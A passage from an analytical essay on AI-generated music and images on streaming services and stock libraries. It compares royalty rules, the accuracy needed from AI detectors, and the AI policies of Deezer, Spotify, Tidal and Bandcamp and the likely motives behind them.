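
A flat fee on every upload would not require a detector. A $1 fee would equal almost three years of earnings for the little-played Spotify tracks that used to average three cents a month. A band that released twelve songs a year would pay $12, while someone who uploaded 1,000 songs a week would pay $52,000. But the fee would not have stopped Smith, who could have paid $100,000 to upload 100,000 songs and still made a large profit. At the same rate, a photographer uploading 3,000 stock pictures would owe $3,000, so an image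 library would have to charge a few cents per picture at most.

Zhang and Zhang instead propose a label for verified humans, which would let buyers search only those creators' work. The proofs of identity they suggest would show that a person owns the account, but that person could still upload generated songs.

### Paying less for synthetic work

A service that can identify synthetic work could pay a lower rate for it, limit it to a separate pool or pay nothing for it. The table shows how much of a €1 million pool would go to human creators, assuming AI plays don't change its size.

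| Rule | AI gets 3% of plays | AI gets 20% of plays |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | €970,000 | €800,000 |
| Each AI play counts as half a play | €985,000 | €889,000 |
| Separate AI pool with 1% of the money | €990,000 | €990,000 |
| No royalty for AI plays | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

A separate pool limits human creators' losses no matter how popular AI music becomes, but it can also pay AI uploaders too much. On Deezer, genuine plays of AI tracks are probably less than half a percent of the total, so a pool of 1% of royalties would at least double AI uploaders' income.

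Rules that deny royalties to AI tracks protect human creators as a group, but not necessarily each one. If subscribers replace an ambient pianist's music with AI tracks, the royalties she would have earned go to the musicians they still play, such as pop stars.

The rules also work only if the money withheld from AI tracks stays in the royalty pool. If the streaming service keeps that money, AI tracks become its cheapest music, and the service gains by steering listeners toward them, as Spotify could with Perfect Fit Content.

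The rules differ in what a service must know and in how people could cheat.

| Rule | Needs AI detection? | Part-AI works | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-centric payout | No | Paid like any other | Hijack real subscribers' accounts |
| Bonus for established artists | No | Paid like any other | Concentrate bot plays on a few artist names |
| Stream minimum | No | Paid like any other | Concentrate bot plays on fewer tracks |
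| Bonus above an earnings threshold | No | Paid like any other | Buy plays to reach the threshold |
| Fee on every upload | No | Charged like any other | Upload fewer tracks and play each one more |
| Charge on AI uploads | Yes | Depends on the cutoff | Hide the use of AI |
| Lower or no royalty for AI | Yes | Depends on the cutoff | Edit the file until the detector misses it |
| Separate AI pool | Yes | Must go in one pool or the other | Use whichever pool pays more per play |

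### How accurate a detector would have to be

A false alarm can cost one musician all the royalties from a song, whereas the loss from a missed AI track is spread thinly across all musicians. Suppose a service pays nothing for AI tracks, which get 0.45% of plays, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of human tracks. If the wrongly flagged tracks get an average number of plays, their makers lose about €10,000 of a €1 million pool. Without the rule, AI tracks would have taken only €4,500. The other human musicians gain both sums, so total human income rises, but most of their gain comes from the musicians who were wrongly flagged.

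Pangram, the detector used on the Amazon novels, reports a 0.04% false-alarm rate for text. At that rate, the loss would be about €400, but the rate may not hold for music. If Deezer's detector had a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 900 of the roughly 90,000 other tracks that arrive each day.

Detectors may also do worse in practice than in their makers' tests. Chaimanowong's review of detection research reports that existing methods often perform poorly on generators they weren't built for and can fail after someone scales or rotates an image, but it gives no error rates. Some AI companies add watermarks or hidden data to their output, but an editing program or a screenshot can remove some of these marks. Before withholding royalties, a service would need error rates from independent tests that included new generators and edited files.

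Asking uploaders to disclose their use of AI would avoid false alarms, but paying a lower royalty on AI work would punish those who answered honestly. None of the Amazon novels in which the detector found AI text had a disclosure for readers.

### Works made partly with AI

If a lower rate applied only to the fully AI-made tracks that Deezer flags, uploaders could avoid it by adding a few seconds of real guitar to a generated song. But a rule that also covered partly AI-made tracks would penalize a singer who can't afford a band and uses a generated backing track. In the Deezer-Ipsos survey, 80% of people wanted labels on both fully AI-made and AI-assisted music. Labels can show how AI was used, but a payout rule would also require deciding how much to pay for each kind of use.

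Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Among the Amazon novels, moving the cutoff for a lower royalty from a quarter of passages to half would raise the royalty on one novel in twenty.

A sliding rate would avoid such jumps. Suppose an author writes 100,000 words and pads the novel with 40,000 generated ones, making it about 29% AI text. Under a no-royalty rule with a 25% cutoff, she would earn nothing. If Amazon instead reduced her payment per page by 29%, she would earn as much from a subscriber who read the whole book as she would have without the padding. If the detector misjudged the AI share by three percentage points, her pay would change by about 4%.

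Streaming services already pay separately for the song and the recording, so a payout rule could treat them differently. If a songwriter used a synthetic voice to perform a song she had written, a service could pay the songwriting royalty and withhold the recording royalty. On Spotify, she would then receive about a fifth of the usual payment.

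## Which platforms adopt these reforms, and why

Most large music services now label some AI music or keep it out of their recommendations, but they generally still pay for it when people play it. Only small services, such as Tidal and Bandcamp, refuse to pay for it or to carry it at all. Listeners' complaints and competition between services explain this pattern better than royalty dilution does, because AI tracks that take royalties from musicians cost the service nothing.

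### What a service gains and loses

A streaming service that pays out 70% of its revenue, as Deezer does, gives rightsholders €700,000 of every €1 million it earns and keeps €300,000. If AI tracks take 3% of plays, human musicians lose €21,000, but the service still keeps €300,000. It would keep the same amount if it stopped paying for AI tracks and left that money in the pool. A fixed share therefore gives a service little financial reason to fight dilution or resist reform.

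Rightsholders could recover the €21,000 from the service by raising their share of revenue to about 72.2%, which would cost the service roughly €22,000, or 7% of what it keeps. Only suppliers that the service cannot do without, such as the major labels, could insist on that. The service would also lose money if AI songs cluttered the search results so badly that subscribers canceled. If 1% left, the service would lose €3,000 and rightsholders €7,000.

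A streaming service saves money when it licenses some music below the usual rate, as Spotify did with Perfect Fit Content. It can also charge subscribers for AI tools. A company that plans to sell such tools has a reason to avoid blanket rules against AI music.

### Labels and recommendations

The table shows each service's rules as of early December 2026.

| Service | Rule for AI music | Paid when a real person plays or buys it? |
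|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labeled and not recommended | Yes |
| Spotify | Spam removed or not recommended; "AI Persona" profiles labeled and not recommended | Yes |
| Apple Music | "Made With AI" label due by the end of 2026 | The label itself doesn't change pay |
| YouTube | Uploaders must disclose AI | Disclosure itself doesn't change pay |
| Amazon Music | Measures against deception, spam and impersonation | No known rule against it |
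| Tidal, since July 15 | Labeled if wholly AI-made | No |
| Tidal, from December 9 | Removed if wholly AI-made | Nothing left to play |
| Bandcamp | Banned if wholly or substantially AI-made | Nothing left to buy |

Deezer withholds royalties only from streams it considers fraudulent, so an AI track earns the normal rate when a real person plays it. Wendel calls excluding AI tracks from recommendations a first step against dilution, and says that removing them or denying them royalties would need "careful consideration". Genuine plays of AI tracks probably account for less than half a percent of Deezer's royalties, so the rule diverts little money from human artists for now. That would change if many listeners began to search for AI music.

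In January 2026, Deezer also began selling its detector to other companies (Deezer, 2026), and Billboard uses it in compiling its charts, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*. Deezer therefore benefits when the industry worries about AI uploads, which is a reason to check its figures against others'. Apple's figures are similar, with fully AI-made music accounting for more than a third of monthly uploads and less than 0.5% of listening, according to Alston's (2026) *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*.

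Spotify's figures are harder to interpret. In October 2026 it reported removing 75 million tracks, but that may be an old count, since Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’* reported the same number when Spotify announced its AI policies in September 2025. Neither that number nor the 50 million tracks kept out of recommendations is a count of AI songs, since Spotify also targets duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can make without AI, according to Paul (2026) in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*.

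Spotify's AI Persona badge, announced on August 11, 2026, describes the performer rather than the music. Artists can declare that their profile doesn't represent a real person. Spotify says it also reviews profiles that look like photorealistic AI identities, starting with those that have larger audiences, and lets artists appeal. A singer who performs her own songs behind an AI-generated face might get the badge, while someone who uploads generated songs under her own name and photograph would not.

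Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that listeners can still follow or search for an AI Persona. Houghton reports that Spotify pays standard royalties on the persona's legitimate streams. A million streams still earn the rightsholder roughly $3,000 to $5,000. Exclusion from recommendations makes it harder for a persona to get streams but doesn't lower the royalty rate.

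Apple relies on disclosure. On August 20 it told labels and distributors that they must tag any content in which AI created "a material portion", Alston reports. Distributors handle so many tracks that they depend on what uploaders tell them, and an uploader who wants to pass as a human musician has a reason to lie. YouTube also asks uploaders to disclose AI, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026). Giella found no explicit AI policy at Amazon Music beyond the measures in the table, while Houghton writes that Amazon and Apple both require AI tags and proof that rightsholders consented to the training.

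### Bans

Bandcamp was an early adopter of a ban on music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI", which it introduced in January 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). Bandcamp sells downloads and records on behalf of musicians and takes a percentage of each sale. It has no shared subscription pool, so an AI album there could not dilute anyone's royalties. Bandcamp must have had another reason for the ban, and it said it wanted to put "human creativity first".

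From July 15, Tidal, which belongs to the payments company Block, labeled wholly AI-made tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, but still accepted them. On November 24 it announced that it would start deleting these tracks on December 9. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal's music business, said that labeling them and cutting off their royalties hadn't been enough.

Tidal's figures support him on that point. Wholly AI-made tracks accounted for 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before the announcement and more than 60% on November 6, although none of them could earn anything on Tidal. This is probably because distributors deliver the same track to many services at once, so an uploader who hopes to be paid by Spotify loses nothing by also sending it to Tidal. Banning AI-made tracks at one small service will probably not reduce uploads either, but it does keep the tracks out of that service's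 catalog.

Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music will do little for human musicians' royalties, since AI tracks already earned none. Tidal also found that 96% of the tracks it had labeled got no streams in the previous three months (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). Musicians may gain from cleaner search results and fewer impostors. Tidal has already removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists.

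Tidal will keep tracks made partly with AI and pay full royalties on them. Before the ban, Tidal's *AI Policy* acknowledged that a track that was 99% AI-made might go unlabeled, because detectors are less reliable on mixed work. Tidal also took no action against AI-written compositions. An uploader who pays a singer to perform a generated song can therefore keep earning on Tidal, though each track would cost perhaps $50 instead of a few cents.

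Tidal's ban will harm wrongly flagged artists more than its earlier labeling policy did, because their tracks will be deleted instead of labeled. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive says its false-alarm rate is below 0.02%. Boles reports that Tidal's 27 million labeled tracks are 6.3% of its catalog, which implies about 400 million others. At 0.02%, the detector would wrongly flag up to 80,000 of them, plus about 20 of the human tracks that arrive each day. Under the earlier policy, an artist could appeal a wrong label through a support form. Boles notes that coverage of the ban mentioned no appeals process.

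Andersen presented Tidal as the first major service to ban AI music, though Qobuz, a small French service, may have done so earlier. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) lists fully AI-made content as prohibited on Qobuz, but Giella writes that the service labels such music and keeps it out of recommendations.

### Spotify's paid remixes

Spotify is also preparing to sell AI music through its paid remix tool, which could, for example, turn a folk song into a dance track or a cover in another participating artist's style. It plans to launch the tool in the first quarter of 2027 and may charge $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) takes these details from the Financial Times, whose sources said neither the date nor the price was final.

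If 5% of Spotify's 293 million subscribers paid $4.50 a month, the tool would bring in about $790 million a year. Spotify hasn't said how it will divide the money. If it kept a third, as it does with music revenue in general, it would earn about $260 million.

Universal, Kobalt, Believe and Merlin, the coalition of independent labels, have agreed to license music to Spotify, which was still negotiating with Sony and Warner at the end of October. Even when a label has signed, only artists who opt in will take part. Spotify and Universal have been meeting artists individually, and one person involved told the Financial Times that current stars were harder to recruit than some veteran acts.

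Gustav Söderström, now Spotify's co-chief executive, has a pitch aimed at those veterans. "If one of your fans creates a remix of your song", he said in September, it increases "the share of the streaming pool that you get". Shares of a pool add up to 100%, so other musicians' shares would fall.

Suppose the artists who take part have half of all plays on a service with a €1 million pool. Remixes of their songs then take 3% of plays, displacing everyone's music evenly, and the royalties go to the original artists. Participants' share rises from 50% to 51.5%, so they gain €15,000 and everyone else loses the same amount. A singer who refuses on principle would lose money because other singers agreed. This resembles Discovery Mode, which a label may join only because its rivals have. The add-on fees could make up for the loss, but only if Spotify puts some of them into the general pool.

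The tool makes Spotify's position on AI clearer. Spotify intends to let subscribers add remixes to playlists and to credit the plays to the original tracks on its charts, while it keeps AI Personas out of its recommendations. Both kinds of music are AI-generated, but the remixes are licensed, based on famous songs and tied to a monthly fee.

### Stock libraries with their own generators

Stock libraries have more to gain than streaming services from selling their own AI output, because many of them pay contributors per license rather than from a fixed share of revenue. If customers move $1 million of spending from contributors' pictures to the library's generator, contributors lose $330,000 at a 33% royalty. The library saves that amount, minus its computing costs and any payments to contributors for training on their work.

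If generated images don't count as downloads, Shutterstock saves nothing when subscribers on its unlimited plans generate some of their images instead of downloading them. Contributors share half of a subscriber's net fee whether she downloads ten pictures or generates nine and downloads one. Shutterstock has a stronger reason to promote the generator on its smaller plans, where it pays contributors per download.

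Two large stock-image libraries have restricted AI images from contributors while offering AI generators of their own. Getty stopped accepting AI images from contributors in September 2022 and introduced its generator a year later. Shutterstock announced in October 2022 that it would offer a generator based on OpenAI's technology, and it barred contributors from selling AI images made elsewhere. Photographers who sell through these companies have avoided the large number of AI uploads that Adobe Stock allowed, but they compete with a generator that the library controls and can place beside its search results.

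Platforms may act to limit legal risk as well as to make a profit. Getty cited legal risk, and a library can vouch for the training data behind its own generator but not behind the generators its contributors use. Both motives lead to the same rule, so the rule alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

### Which explanation fits best

Pressure from labels clearly shaped one earlier reform. As part of the payout plan it developed with Universal, Deezer (2023) said it intended to replace noise recordings, which got about 2% of streams, with its own background sounds that would earn no royalties. Deezer pays out a fixed share of revenue, so the change would not have reduced its total royalty payments. It would have moved about €20,000 of every €1 million in royalties from noise uploaders to other rightsholders, including Universal.

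The evidence for label pressure on AI rules is weaker. The major labels asked for a ban on AI slop in the charts, and Universal and Sony have sued the distributor DistroKid over AI music, according to a headline on Houghton's site. But Spotify, which needs the labels' catalogs, still pays royalties on AI tracks, which reduces the labels' income. Tidal's ban also covers everything made wholly with Suno, the source of 94% of Tidal's labeled tracks. It makes no exception for the models that Suno trained under license from Warner, BMG and Believe. A service acting mainly for the labels would be more likely to exempt generators that pay them.

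Concern for reputation fits the large services better. Spotify says it introduced the AI Persona badge because listeners disliked discovering that an artist wasn't real, and that it chose which tracks to hide partly based on skips and complaints. When Tidal introduced its labels, its editor-in-chief, Tony Gervino, said many subscribers didn't want to hear wholly AI-made music, according to The Next Web (2026). Companies tend to cite their customers whatever their motives, so these statements prove little by themselves. The rules are better evidence, because the large services have changed the labels and recommendations that listeners notice but left royalties, which listeners don't notice, unchanged.

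Wendel reports that in Deezer's latest survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-made music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out, and 61% would listen at least once out of curiosity. A service that wanted to please these users would label AI music and let them hide it, but would not ban it.

Cost savings explain less of Tidal's decision. Boles argues that deleting AI tracks saves Tidal the expense of storing, indexing and recommending them. If each of the 29 million tracks that Andersen expects to delete takes up 30 megabytes, they fill about 870 terabytes. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one copy costs around $210,000 a year. That is a modest sum, and Tidal will still have to scan every new track. Boles's other point, that deleting music almost nobody plays annoys few subscribers, is more persuasive, but it explains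 why the ban was easy rather than why Tidal wanted it.

Competition best explains why small services go further than large ones. Tidal can't match Spotify's size, but it can promise a catalog without AI tracks. Deezer's playlist checker, which Dent (2026) describes in *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*, works on competing services. Deezer's finding that 57% of people had AI tracks in their playlists also concerns competitors, since it is based on about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October. A single AI track puts a person in the 57%, so the figure is weak evidence of how much AI music they play.

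Rivalry doesn't explain why Deezer sells its detector to the industry, which helps competitors catch up, or why Andersen encouraged other services to copy Tidal's ban. Income from the detector and a wish for publicity could account for these choices. On the present evidence, reputation best explains what the large services do, and rivalry best explains the extra steps that small ones take. Pressure from labels may matter more than it appears to, because labels and services negotiate in private.

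### What future conduct would reveal

The explanations predict different reactions if AI music becomes popular. A service that cares mainly about what listeners think would relax its rules as more people chose AI songs. A service under pressure from labels would tighten them, because AI songs would take more of the labels' royalties, but it would probably exempt songs from licensed generators. If Tidal kept its ban even as subscribers left for services with AI music, its commitment to human musicians would look more genuine.

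The timing of Spotify's deals could also help explain its motives. If Spotify stopped paying for unlicensed AI tracks soon after it signed Sony or Warner, label pressure would be a likely cause, especially if the new rule exempted licensed music. A service that wanted to cut costs would delete unplayed tracks, whether made by people or AI, or charge for uploads, neither of which Tidal has announced.

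One could test the rivalry explanation with subscriber numbers. If Tidal gained subscribers after December 9 and larger services then adopted bans, competition would probably be the reason. If the larger services adopted bans without losing subscribers, complaints or labels would be more likely causes.

Spotify already uses skips and complaints to decide which tracks to hide, so its remix tool will provide a direct test of those reasons. Once remixes are available, the company could compare how often listeners skip them with how often they skip the hidden tracks. If the rates were equal and Spotify kept recommending the remixes, it would be choosing what listeners hear based on the license and the monthly fee.
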